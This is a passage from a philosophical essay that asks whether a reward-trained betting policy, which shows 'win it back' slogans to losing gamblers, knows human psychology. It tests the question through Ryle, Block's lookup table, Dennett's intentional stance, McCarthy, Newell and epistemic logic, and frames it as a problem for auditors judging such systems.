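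The requirement of a practical grasp answers an obvious objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* illustrates with a swimming lesson. An instructor points at a swimmer and says, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The pupil correctly believes this but would still sink. Stanley and Williamson reply that the pupil knows the right fact but doesn't grasp it practically. Critics call the notion of a practical grasp obscure and suspect that it brings in Ryle's know-how under another name. Pavese has tried to make it precise by comparing it to a computer program. On this account, to represent a task practically is to break it down into steps one can already carry out. Bzdak raises a different problem, the case of an amnesic patient who gains know-how but no new knowledge of facts.

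Stanley and Williamson also answer Ryle's regress by saying that only intentional actions require know-how. Hannah digests food, for example, but she doesn't know how to. Using knowledge need not be an intentional action either, so it needn't require further knowledge. The encyclopedia gives the example of a driver who brakes because there is a red light ahead, without intentionally contemplating that fact.

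Stanley and Williamson's view would not rule out a policy that exploits people but cannot state anything about them, since the driver doesn't state anything either. But the view matters to the judge in two ways.

If knowing how to raise losing customers' stakes is knowing that some method, such as showing slogan A, is a way to raise them, then a policy could know how to do this without knowing that losing customers feel an urge to recover their money. Similarly, a cook can know that salt keeps meat from spoiling without knowing anything about bacteria.

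The other difference is that the policy must act intentionally. Otherwise it exploits gamblers only in the way that Hannah digests food. On Henry Ashton's definition, intention requires foresight, so the judge would first have to decide whether the policy foresees that losers will stake more. Ryle's test is more useful to an outside observer because it can at least begin with the policy's behavior.

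### Block's machine

Ryle held that we judge whether a performance is intelligent by inquiring into abilities and habits, not causes. The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that how a system produces its behavior matters too.

Block starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Judges are easy to fool, which weakens the test. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father" and returning stock questions about them. It was about 200 lines of code, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately.

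So Block removes the judge and gives the behaviorist the strongest definition he can construct. He supposes that someone has defined a "sensible" reply without mentioning minds. Intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, is then the capacity to give a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks. Because the definition covers every sequence, a system can't pass just because the questions happened to suit it. This extends Ryle's demand for varied conditions to every possible conversation.

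Block's definition refers to a *capacity* because a disposition would be too narrow. A paralyzed person and someone pretending to be stupid aren't disposed to reply sensibly, but both could if their condition or motives were different. Referring to a capacity also protects the definition from the standard objections to behaviorism, which rely on people who hide or fake their mental states. Someone in no pain can act as if in pain, but it is hard to see how anyone without intelligence could have the capacity to pretend perfectly to be intelligent.

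Block then describes a machine that has the capacity but, he argues, no intelligence. There are only so many letters, and a person can type only so fast, so the number of conversations that fit into an hour is finite. Block imagines a huge team of programmers who list them all and store on tape those in which one party's remarks are sensible throughout. When someone types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the person replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. In a simpler version, the programmers write a single reply to each possible remark at each point, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

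The machine can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, so it counts as intelligent under the definition. Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Whenever it makes a clever pun, a programmer had already thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation. Block compares it to a man he calls Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. People would stop calling Jones a genius once they learned that he was copying.

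The machine in Block's example is a counterexample to the behaviorist definition because the machine itself has the capacity to give sensible replies. Its programmers finished their work before the conversation began, and nobody else takes part. A two-way radio also gives sensible replies that somebody else thought of, but it lacks the capacity itself because the person at the other end has to hear the questions.

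Block denies that his reasoning applies to every program just because somebody wrote it. If engineers build a machine that can learn and solve problems, he argues, its intelligence is its own, just as a child's intelligence isn't its parents'. In a footnote he adds that the lookup machine would be no more intelligent if it had arisen by cosmic accident, without programmers. So the programmers explain why the machine looks intelligent, but it lacks intelligence because its processing is so elementary.

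Block concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the information processing behind it, a view he calls psychologism. On this view, two systems could match in everything they do and would do, yet only one of them be intelligent. He allows that Martians with psychological mechanisms quite different from ours could be intelligent. He claims only that the kind of processing in his machine doesn't qualify, and he admits that he can't say exactly what "richness" the machine lacks.

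### A table of exploitative replies

The same construction works for exploitation. Suppose the betting site has a chat window, and the owners hire a vast team of con artists and psychologists. For every conversation a customer could have in an hour, the team writes down the next reply most likely to make the customer bet more. The site then runs a program that looks up the conversation so far and sends the stored reply.

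This program would pass Ryle's tests for as long as the chat lasts. If a customer ignores one appeal, the program seems to learn from the failure, because the refusal is part of the conversation it looks up and the next reply takes it into account. It also has a reply for a customer who mentions a heavy loss on a rival site. But the program only matches text, and the people who wrote its replies are the ones who understand gamblers.

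Ryle would probably want to agree, since he credited the clock's performance to the people responsible for it. But he also wrote that sensible acts differ from silly ones in their procedure, "not their parentage". The table's visible procedure is as good as an expert's, so a judge who looks only at behavior has no grounds for crediting its performance to its makers, as Ryle did with the clock.

Block's argument is about intelligence, and applying it to knowledge of people takes a further step. A book about gambling contains many facts about gamblers, but nobody says the book knows anything about them. The lookup table is a much longer book with a search program attached. Anyone who agrees that the book knows nothing has a reason to say the same of the table, but someone who counts any store of usable information as knowledge won't be persuaded.

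The original betting policy is itself a lookup table with eight entries. Training filled them in, so we can't say that the policy merely reflects what its programmers knew about gamblers. Given Block's footnote, though, this does little to show that the policy knows human psychology, because looking up one of eight entries is as elementary as processing gets, wherever the entries came from.

### How large the table would be

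The table of replies could never exist, because there are too many possible conversations to list. Block cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words, and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 such sentences, there are 10^1,500 possible conversations.

Even a short exchange is too long. Say that each customer message is one of these 10^15 sentences and that the table needs an entry for every possible series of messages:

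| Customer messages | Entries needed | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^15 | |
| 2 | 10^30 | |
| 4 | 10^60 | The Earth has about 10^50 atoms |
| 6 | 10^90 | The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms |

These figures leave out spelling mistakes, nonsense, and messages of any other length. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) allowed for messages of up to 500 characters, made up mostly of common words, and counted about 10^367 possible messages at each turn. A table for fifty exchanges would then need more than 10^17,000 entries.

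Block thinks his argument holds even though the machine is too big to exist. The behaviorist's definition is supposed to say what intelligence *is*, so a single conceivable counterexample refutes it, just as one conceivable married bachelor would refute the definition of "bachelor". He repeats the point in a later essay, *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, where he says that conceptual possibility is enough.

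Dennett raised a more practical objection to Block, that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without a combinatorial explosion, the runaway growth of the lookup table described above. Block answers first that this amended definition sets a condition on how the system works inside, so anyone who adopts it has already accepted psychologism. His second answer is that the condition is hard to state. If a system must avoid the explosion altogether, human beings may not qualify, since our brains may only postpone it for long enough to get by. If postponing it is enough, some cleverly shortened version of the lookup machine may also qualify.

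The first answer is right, but it requires little information about the policy. A judge can tell whether a policy is a giant table from how much memory it takes up, without understanding how it works.

### Whether the table gives itself away

Other critics reject Block's conclusion that behavior isn't enough. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami argues that the machine's linguistic behavior, not the nature of its processing, disqualifies it. If so, Block's example supports a version of behaviorism. Ben-Yami takes up Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

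A lookup table can't cover events that happened after it was written, and it stops when its entries run out. If it has only one reply for each remark, two people who type the same things will get the same answers. McDermott points out that the judges in the Turing test must therefore not compare notes.

Block replies to the first two of these. The programmers could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who hasn't heard any news for 25 years, and such a person is still intelligent. People's conversations also end, because people die. A person with unlimited memory and patience could presumably go on forever, and the machine could not, but saying so requires distinguishing a person's memory and motivation from their ability to think. Block argues that a strict behaviorist isn't entitled to such distinctions.

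Neither side's case depends on the situation of a judge who has a real system and limited tests. In that situation, Ben-Yami's position is a good guide even if Block is right about the concept of intelligence. An auditor can usually tell that a customer-service chatbot runs on stored replies by asking about yesterday's match, keeping the conversation going longer than usual, and sending the same messages from two accounts.

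### Where the entries would come from

McDermott also challenges the example by asking how anyone could fill in the table. If actors invent all the replies, the machine only passes on what the actors thought, with a delay. He imagines actors who write their replies one message ahead of the conversation, then two, then three, until they have written the whole table in advance. Nobody would accept the early stages as a fair test of a machine, because the judge is talking to the actors, and McDermott sees no point at which a longer delay changes this.

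He then describes a way to fill in the table without actors. Take a program that plays matching pennies by counting a player's heads and tails and betting on whichever is ahead, or on heads if they are level. In a three-round game, it can find itself in only seven situations:

| Player's choices so far | Program's bet |
|---|---|
| None | Heads |
| Heads | Heads |
| Tails | Tails |
| Heads, heads | Heads |
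| Heads, tails | Heads |
| Tails, heads | Heads |
| Tails, tails | Tails |

A table with these seven rows plays exactly like the program, although it doesn't count anything. A table for twenty rounds would need 1,048,575 rows.

McDermott supposes that cognitive scientists have written a program that models a person's mind well enough to pass the Turing test. A series of mechanical steps could turn that program into Block's table without changing its behavior at any step. If the program had beliefs at the start, McDermott sees no plausible step at which it would lose them. We therefore can't dismiss the possibility that the table is intelligent. He thinks people find the table obviously stupid because they picture someone looking things up in it, when they should consider the table as a whole.

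This argument is weaker than it looks. A heap of sand doesn't stop being a heap when we remove any particular grain, but we can still end up with no heap. The steps also change how the program arrives at its replies, which is what Block thinks matters. But McDermott shows that Block can't simply assume the table is stupid.

His question about origins is more useful to the judge than his answer about the table's mind. He notes that almost all possible tables would print gibberish. If one of them reliably exploited people, its entries would be very unlikely to have arisen by chance. They would have come from people who knew how to exploit others or from a process that had found outputs that worked.

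### When the policy is far smaller than the table

Real policies that handle many situations are far smaller than the lookup tables that would reproduce their behavior. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained to win approval from simulated users has 8 billion parameters, or about 1.3 × 10^11 bits at 16 bits each. That is about one bit for every 8,000 of the 10^15 possible opening messages, so the chatbot could not store even a separate yes-or-no decision for each message. It must treat many messages alike because of something they have in common.

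The judge can therefore rule out Block's machine. If a small policy also exploits people in situations that nobody foresaw, it isn't echoing anyone in the way that Jones echoed the grandmasters. The judge can then say that the ability is the system's own, at least in the sense that nobody else worked out its replies and stored them.

However, a small policy may contain some stored replies. Block imagined a hybrid machine with a modest number of stored conversations and some tricks like ELIZA's. An auditor who tries only the most common situations might see only the stored replies. It's safer to draw situations at random from all those the policy might face. If stored replies covered half of these situations and the policy failed in the rest, it would have about a one in a million chance of succeeding in all twenty of a random sample of twenty.

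Small size does not show that a policy is clever either, since ELIZA was small too. If the betting policy read the last twenty results, it would face 1,048,576 possible records, and the one-line rule "A after a loss, otherwise B" would cover them all. Small size shows only that the policy follows some general rule. To find out whether that rule amounts to know-how in Ryle's sense, the judge still has to change the slogans, the customers and the payoffs, and see whether the policy's choices change to match.

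The comparison gives no evidence that the original betting policy has an ability, because eight bits are enough to store its full table. A judge who uses Ryle's criterion should therefore say that the policy has only a profitable habit. If the engineers let it read more of each customer's history and retrained it, it might begin to treat customers who never chase differently from those who do, which would be evidence of an ability.

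## Judging by best interpretation: the intentional stance

By Ryle's test, the betting policy has a profitable habit rather than a skill. Yet an engineer who says "it thinks slogan A works on people who are losing" predicts its behavior quickly and correctly. In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict a great deal of its behavior by treating it as a rational agent, as the engineer does, and that there is nothing more to being a believer.

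### Three ways to predict a system

Dennett calls his three strategies for prediction *stances*. An observer who takes the **physical stance** predicts what a thing will do from its materials, the forces acting on it, and the laws of physics. A cook does a simple version of this when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The physical stance always works in principle, but the calculation is infeasible for anything complicated.

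An observer who takes the **design stance** ignores what a thing is made of and assumes it will do what it was designed to do. Anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or silicon chips. The prediction fails if the clock is broken or too cold to work, and the observer then has to go back to predicting from physics.

The **intentional stance** helps when even the design is out of reach. Few people could follow a chess program step by step, but they can predict that it won't take a knight if doing so would cost it a rook. Dennett's procedure has four steps, and the observer then compares the prediction with what the system does:

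1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

Dennett's rule for the second step is to assume the system believes all the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. People in a room don't normally learn how many of the others wear glasses, because the number doesn't interest them. A false belief needs a special history, which mostly consists of true beliefs. For example, someone may believe a false rumor because they correctly believe that a clever and honest friend told it to them. The observer also starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational, and revises this where the system falls short.

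The prediction is often a short list of actions rather than a single one. A typical chess position allows many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering.

Dennett says observers are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it works is an objective fact, so on this theory belief is not only in the eye of the beholder. He imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone, including the finger movements that dial an order for 500 shares of General Motors. They would still miss something if they did not see that countless other movements could have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

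### The steps applied to the betting policy

The site built the policy to increase stakes, so the observer assigns it that desire. The observer then assigns the beliefs the policy ought to have, given its experience. It receives each returning customer's last three results, so it ought to believe, for example, that a particular customer has just lost three bets. The stakes that followed each offer in training also shaped it, so it ought to believe that A brings in more than B after losses and less after wins. It has never received information about customers' ages or their bets on other sites, so the observer assigns no beliefs about those. A rational agent with this desire and these beliefs would offer A to customers on a losing run and B to the rest, and the site's records show that the policy does this.

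The prediction is right about every record, but it adds little, because the one-line rule "A after losses, otherwise B" predicts the same offers. Dennett refuses to count a lectern as a believer for a similar reason. We could say the lectern wants to stay where it is, but we already knew it would stay put.

The policy is closer to Dennett's simplest real case, the thermostat. He is willing to grant a thermostat half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold, but he doubts that they are really about heat, because the same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if somebody connected it to different parts. The betting rule is likewise about gamblers only because of its connections. It could run a greenhouse unchanged if its three inputs recorded whether each of the last three days was hot and its two outputs opened or closed a vent.

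Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. Its builders add an eye that can recognize shivering people, an ear, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs the device could do without being rebuilt. If its surroundings change, its internal state changes in response. Eventually we can't imagine it working anywhere else, and then we say it has beliefs about this room and its heat. A system that talked to gamblers, remembered what each had said and tried a different appeal when one failed would be closer to the improved thermostat than to the simple one, because it couldn't control the heat in a greenhouse without being rebuilt.

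### When an ascription is legitimate and when it is useful

The computer scientist John McCarthy had already defended the idea that thermostats have beliefs. His *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) separates two standards for ascribing a mental quality to a machine. The ascription is *legitimate* when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and *useful* when it helps us understand the machine's structure or behavior, or repair or improve it.

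McCarthy (1983), in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, discusses a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold and off when it is a degree too hot. He ascribes to it exactly three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot or OK), none of them about whether the heat is on, and the goal that the room should be OK. He considers these ascriptions legitimate but hardly useful, because anyone can understand a thermostat without them. He compares the thermostat to the number one and a stone to zero. Nobody would need numbers if every set had a single member, but a theory of numbers is better for including one.

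Ascribing beliefs to machines becomes useful when someone has to repair a larger system. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house was too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace's thermostat wrongly believed that the water was too cold. Neither did, because the fault was a stuck valve that kept the downstairs controller from shutting off the hot water. Similarly, if the betting site began showing "win it back" to customers who had just won, an engineer might ask whether the policy believed they had lost, and then find that the site was recording canceled bets as losses.

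McCarthy also sets standards for the whole set of beliefs an observer assigns to a machine. The set should include the obvious consequences of its beliefs, be as consistent as possible, and change sensibly as the machine receives new information. The beliefs should make sense of the machine's behavior as an attempt to reach its goals. Between two assignments that explain the behavior equally well, he prefers the one with fewer beliefs. A machine then believes something if *every* reasonably good assignment includes that belief.

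Suppose one observer ascribes to the betting policy only beliefs about which offer brings in more, and another adds the belief that customers who lose want their money back. Both ascriptions explain every offer. The added belief explains nothing more, so McCarthy's preference for fewer beliefs rules it out.

McCarthy doubts that radically different assignments will often do equally well. He compares the observer to someone breaking a code, who almost never finds two solutions unless the message is very short. A policy that makes only eight decisions is like a very short message, so its offers fit both a system that wants larger stakes and one that wants to console people. An observer is much more likely to find a single best interpretation of a system that handles thousands of different situations.

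McCarthy's test of legitimacy also counts against saying that the policy "knows that losers chase their losses". If we say this of a bookmaker, we expect the bookmaker to be wary of lending money to a friend on a losing streak. We can't expect anything similar of the policy. Saying that the policy "takes this customer to be on a losing run" meets the test better, because we learn roughly what we would learn if the same were said of a clerk with the same records.

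### Newell's knowledge level

Allen Newell, another founder of artificial intelligence, turned this way of thinking into a definition of knowledge in 1982. Engineers describe a computer at several levels, including circuits, logic gates and programs, and can mostly ignore the levels below the one they are working on. Newell proposed a further level above the program, the *knowledge level*, where an observer describes a system only by its goals, possible actions and knowledge. The observer applies one law, that if the system knows an action will lead to one of its goals, it chooses that action. The system's knowledge is whatever the observer must ascribe to it in order to compute its behavior from its goals using this law.

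Newell doesn't require knowledge to be true or well supported, so most philosophers would call it belief. He also denies that it is a data structure in the machine's memory. Symbols in memory can represent knowledge, but an observer usually can't list everything a system knows. In a chess position, a good player may need to know whether the queen can take a pawn, whether it could take it if the bishop moved, and so on without any clear end.

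The betting policy is an exception. Given the goal of larger stakes, the observer can compute all of the policy's behavior from eight facts, each about which offer brings in more after a particular record. Newell accepted that a system could have a finite stock of knowledge but thought that it would be extremely limited.

He also warned that the method often fails. In a story by Frank Stockton, a princess knows that one of two doors hides a tiger and the other a beautiful rival, and she signals to her lover which to open. Even a complete account of what she knows and wants doesn't tell us which door she chose, because her goals conflict. The same problem could arise if the betting site trained its policy both to raise stakes and to keep customers from complaining. The observer can predict an offer that serves both goals, but when the goals conflict, the observer has to look at how the policy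 weighs them.

### Can reward history predict as well?

The betting policy can also be described simply from the design stance, as repeating what earned reward. Training made the policy more likely to make the more profitable offer after each record, so an observer can predict all eight decisions without mentioning beliefs. To choose between the two descriptions, the observer has to find situations where their predictions differ.

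The eight-entry rule offers few such situations, so suppose that the site replaces it with a language model. The model reads the customer's record and the text of the slogans available that day. As before, the site trains it with only slogans A and B.

The observer can start by testing the system on new offers. Suppose a customer has lost three times, and the system must choose between "Back-to-back wins every night", which shares words with "win it back", and "Recoup what you dropped", which shares its appeal. A system that repeats well-rewarded wording should choose the first, while one that knows what losing customers want should choose the second. One choice is weak evidence, but across twenty such pairs, a system that guessed would choose the offer with the same appeal fifteen or more times only about 2% of the time.

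A defender of the reward description could reply that the system repeats what earned reward, namely appeals to getting money back. But "repeat" has no definite meaning until we say which features of the old offers have to recur. If the description predicts new choices only when it mentions the customers' wish to recover their money, it explains how the system acquired the information we ascribe to it, and is no longer a rival to that ascription.

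Testing the system on people who respond differently requires more care. Suppose the site opens in a town where people who lose want to stop betting, and slogan A puts them off. At first, both descriptions predict that the system will show A. A rational agent whose experience came from the old town would expect the new customers to behave the same way, so an observer taking the intentional stance would ascribe a false belief to the system. The two descriptions make different predictions only once the system receives evidence about the new town. If it can read the latest stakes and switches to B without retraining, its past rewards for A no longer predict what it does. But if it can't read them, continuing to show A isn't evidence against belief, because a person who hadn't learned of the difference would do the same.

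The most informative test is to change the system's goal. Someone who understands why losing customers chase their losses can use that knowledge to protect them as well as to exploit them. Suppose the owners instruct the system to get losing customers to take a break. An observer who goes only by its reward history should predict that it will still use slogan A. An observer who thinks it believes that A tempts losing customers to continue should predict that it will drop A and every similar appeal, though nobody has rewarded it for doing so. The original eight-entry policy can't take this test, because it has no input for a goal.

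A language model might pass the tests because its earlier training included a lot of text about gambling, rather than because of anything it learned from the site's customers. The observer can check by giving the same tests to the version of the model from before the site trained it.

These tests matter because, as the philosopher Jonathan Bennett says in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, belief and desire belong in an explanation when they unify cases that have nothing else in common. An animal may look for food in many ways, each with a different trigger, and a physiologist would probably find nothing that these behaviors share and others lack. The rule "A after losses" already unifies everything the eight-entry policy does. For a system that passes all three tests, an observer would need separate rules for the new slogans, the new town and the new goal, whereas a single belief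 about losing customers would cover all three.

Which description the observer needs therefore depends on what the system will face. An auditor of the eight-entry policy is better off with the reward description, which is shorter and correctly predicts that the policy will keep doing the same thing if its customers change. A regulator who has to anticipate what a conversational system will say next month can't list the situations in advance, and so needs to know what the system assumes people want. But a description that predicted well in old situations may still fail in new ones. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a forum post on Dennett's essay, points out that a guarantee also requires assumptions about how the system works inside.

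### Whose knowledge is it?

Slogan A may work because customers who have lost money want it back, even though the policy doesn't know this. It may seem that someone else must know it.

Some orchids have flowers that look and smell like a female insect. A male tries to mate with the flower, picks up pollen and carries it to the next one. The flower has these features because males respond to the look and scent of females, but neither the orchid nor the insect is aware of this reason. Dennett calls it a *free-floating rationale*, meaning a reason that explains why a feature exists although nobody has ever had that reason in mind. He observes that we often begin by crediting the reason to the individual creature, then credit it to evolution when we find that the creature is too simple to have it. But natural selection has no mind, so it didn't recognize the reason either. Dennett calls abilities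 of this kind "competence without comprehension".

Web designers can produce the same result with an A/B test, which shows two versions of a page to visitors at random and keeps the more successful one. Google's engineers ran their first in 2000 to find out how many search results to put on a page. The winning version may exploit a human tendency that nobody on the team has thought of.

The team may also believe a wrong explanation. Dan McKinley, an engineer who warns that people like to make up stories about data, ran an A/B test on the search pages of the online marketplace Etsy. He then looked for measures that had changed with at least 95% confidence. In one group, 9% more visitors registered, but 7.4% fewer followed another user. A team that tracks 100 measures should expect about five to pass this threshold by luck, even if the two versions are equally good, yet it could easily invent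 a theory of shoppers that explained both changes. The designers' confidence in their explanation is therefore poor evidence that anyone knows why a design works.

To decide who knows why slogan A works, a judge can ask who would act differently if the reason no longer applied. If A stopped raising stakes, the policy would keep showing it, because its training ended at launch. If the training procedure were still running, it would soon move the policy toward B. An observer would therefore predict more by treating the policy and its training procedure as one agent than by treating the policy alone as an agent. But the combined system responds only to the stakes, whatever causes them. An engineer who understood the customers' motive could predict, before any trial, that A would fail with people playing for free chips, who have nothing to win back. The training procedure would move the policy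 away from A only after trying it on them.

If neither the engineers nor anyone else could make this prediction, the reason is free-floating. The blog post *Dan Dennett, "Everybody talks that way"* (2015) objects that talk of free-floating rationales is redundant, since it adds nothing to the observed pattern and makes nothing more predictable. The objection is fair for a single orchid, whose flower will be the same whatever we say about reasons. But where selection continues, the rationale helps us predict its results. If we know that a slogan survives because losing customers want their money back, we can expect continued training to drop it for customers who play with free chips.

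Some philosophers think that selection can give a system knowledge of its own. *Teleosemantics* is the theory that a mental state represents whatever it has the function of responding to, and that its function depends on why natural selection favored it. For example, certain states in a toad's visual system represent small, dark, moving objects because toads with those states caught more flies. Goldstein and Levinstein (*Philosophy of AI*, 2026) argue that training can do the same for a language model, since it selects weights (the numbers that determine the model's behavior) that reduce the model's errors. On this theory, some state of a trained policy might represent a human tendency even though nobody intended it to. But an observer who sees only behavior can't identify that state, so they can't say what training selected it for.

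### Fixed lures and policies that adjust

An orchid presents the same flower to every insect, including one it has already fooled. The betting site would also have a fixed lure if it showed slogan A to everyone. With half of the customers on a losing run, it would take an average of $22.50, from $30 for losers and $15 for winners. The policy averages $25 because it uses each customer's record, so half of its $5 surplus over the $20 baseline comes from adjusting to the customer's situation.

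Some policies also adjust to a person's responses during an interaction. An investigator can measure how much this matters by replaying a policy's actions to someone else. Suppose a program wins 55% of its rounds of matching pennies against Ann, and the investigator then plays the same sequence of moves against Ben. If the program gained by following Ann's choices, the replay should win only about half its rounds, because Ben's choices had no influence on the moves. If the program gained from a habit that both players share, such as starting with heads, the replay should keep part of the advantage.

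Dezfouli and colleagues' adversaries would probably differ from one another on this test. The one that steered people toward a particular square responded to each volunteer's choices, so it should lose much of its effect on replay. The one that timed the rare symbols in the space-bar task did not respond to what each volunteer did, so its sequence should work just as well when replayed. That sequence was a lure for the average person, like the flower but more elaborate.

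This difference affects whose knowledge the judge should credit. The features that make a fixed lure work were set before the person encountered it, so any credit belongs to its designers or selection process. A policy that adapts to how a particular person reacts has learned something its designers could not have known. The intentional stance then helps predict the policy itself, because the observer has to track what it has had a chance to learn about that person. But such knowledge need not be psychological, since a program that counts how often Ann picks heads or tails learns only about her choices.

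### How philosophers interpret current AI systems

Several philosophers have applied *interpretationism*, the general name for views like Dennett's, to language models and to *language agents*, programs that use a language model to plan and act over time. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss an agent whose conversations over a day gradually lead to a party. They argue that unless we ascribe to the agent the goal of holding the party, we can find little that unifies the conversations or explains how the party came about. The betting policy gives us no such reason to ascribe a goal, because its decisions don't build toward anything.

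*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) uses interpretationism to explain why language models can invent names for new things. This would be puzzling if a model only passed on what people had already written, as a library does, but not if it had beliefs and intentions. The paper emphasizes that, under interpretationism, very simple creatures can have such attitudes without being conscious or intelligent. A judge can therefore say that a policy believes something about customers without thinking that it is conscious or clever.

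In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) examined whether language models have internal representations and robust dispositions to act. According to Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Goldstein and Levinstein find it easier to argue for beliefs and desires from a model's internal states than by interpretationism, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model but have much less behavioral evidence for it than for people. Our judge can't inspect the policy's internal states, so it has only the weaker, behavioral evidence.

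Friedman and Duede think that researchers rely too much on looking inside models. A common method is to train a *probe*, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and predicts, say, whether the model is processing a true sentence. But a probe for truth may instead detect something that usually goes along with it, such as being widely believed by experts. A probe may also be unable to distinguish belief from *acceptance*, which means treating a claim as good enough to act on without believing it. For example, a defense lawyer may accept, for the purposes of the trial, that a client is innocent.

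Friedman and Duede's remedy is to test the system's behavior in many contexts. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same when the practical stakes change, whereas acceptance depends on the stakes. Suppose a conversational betting system treats a customer as eager to win money back. An observer could raise the penalty for annoying customers while keeping the customer's messages the same. If the system stops treating the customer this way, it had probably only accepted the assumption. If it stops only when the customer writes "I'm not bothered about the money", belief is the better interpretation. The eight-entry policy takes neither penalties nor messages as input, so this test can't show whether it believes anything.

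Critics such as DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, still argue that interpretationism credits artificial systems with mental states they lack. Many interpretationists accept that even simple systems have beliefs of some kind, as Dennett does for clams and thermostats. McCarthy's reply is to be liberal about which machines can have some mental qualities, but conservative about ascribing any particular one. This would mean accepting that the betting policy believes a customer is on a losing run, but denying that it knows how losing feels.

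*Two Improvements to the Intentional Stance Theory* objects that Dennett's account is circular. It explains belief by the success of the intentional stance, but explains the stance as treating something as though it had beliefs and desires. This would teach little to someone who didn't already understand those words. A judge who does understand them can still compare predictions, as in the tests with new slogans and new goals, so the objection weakens the theory of what belief *is* more than it weakens the method. The circularity becomes a practical problem when two judges disagree about what a system "ought" to believe. McCarthy's *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) suggests why such disagreements may have no answer. Concepts like belief have meaning only within approximate theories, and people destroy them by demanding a definition that works in every conceivable case.

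Block's lookup table is harder to answer, because interpretationists also judge by behavior. If a table always had the right reply for a gambler, the best interpretation would be that it understood gamblers. Dennett replies that his criterion, though it mentions only prediction, severely limits what could be inside a genuine believer, because a system has to be internally complex to respond appropriately to so many changes in its surroundings. This rules out a lookup table only because nobody could build one large enough, so a judge should still check a system's size before trusting the interpretation.

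## Reading knowledge off behavior with formal methods

Two judges who take the intentional stance can disagree about what a system ought to believe, and the stance gives them no way to settle the disagreement. Computer scientists and control theorists have developed definitions that leave less room for dispute. A judge states some assumptions, observes the system's behavior, and can then prove that an ascription of knowledge follows. The difficulty is in the assumptions. Depending on the method, the judge has to supply a list of situations that could arise, a goal and a working description of the people involved, or a system that will pursue many different goals on request.

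### Knowledge as what holds in every possible situation

Engineers who design computer networks often talk about what each machine knows. They say, for example, that a machine knows another is ready once it has received an acknowledgement. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses defined this kind of knowledge precisely in the 1980s. In the same decade, Stanley Rosenschein's theory of situated automata applied a similar definition to robots and other machines that act in the physical world.

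Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, builds the definition from two ideas. A *run* is one complete possible history of everything in the system. An agent's *local state* is the information it can use at a given moment to choose its action. An agent knows a fact if the fact is true at every moment, in every possible run, at which the agent is in that same local state. Writing s(r, t) for the agent's local state at moment t of run r:

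The agent knows φ at (r, t) if φ is true at every (r′, t′) where s(r′, t′) = s(r, t).

The betting policy's local state is the site's record of the customer's last three results. If the site records results correctly, every customer with the record "loss, loss, loss" has lost three bets in a row, so the policy knows this about each of them. If the site sometimes records canceled bets as losses, some customers with the same record have not lost three bets in a row. The policy then doesn't know that a customer with this record has lost three in a row, even when the record is correct.

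Knowledge in this sense is always true, because the actual situation is one of the situations that count. It requires no reasoning. Moses applies the definition to the switch of a bed lamp. In the "off" position, the switch knows that the lamp is unlit. In the "on" position, it knows that the lamp is lit only if the bulb can never burn out. An outside observer ascribes this knowledge, and the ascription depends on which runs the observer considers possible.

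This dependence matters for the claim "the policy knows that losers chase their losses". If the judge considers only towns where losers do chase, that fact is true in every possible situation, so the policy knows it whatever the customer's record, as does any other system, even a clock. If the judge also considers towns where losers don't chase, the record "loss, loss, loss" occurs in both kinds of town, so a policy whose state is only that record doesn't know which kind it is in. But the judge could count the rule that training produced as part of the policy's state. If training yields "A after losses" only in towns where losers chase, a policy with that rule knows that they do.

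A judge who uses this definition therefore has to state which situations are possible and what belongs to the policy's state. The definition is also strict. If training produced the rule in even one non-chasing town out of a thousand, the policy would not count as knowing anything about the matter.

### Acting on a condition requires knowing it

In Moses's example, a bank builds its cash machines to pay out only when the customer's account holds enough money. Alice has plenty, but the machine has lost its connection to the bank and refuses her. The bank's rule concerns only the account balance, not what the machine knows. But a machine that paid without knowing the balance could pay someone whose account was empty, so to follow the rule it must pay only when it knows the account holds enough.

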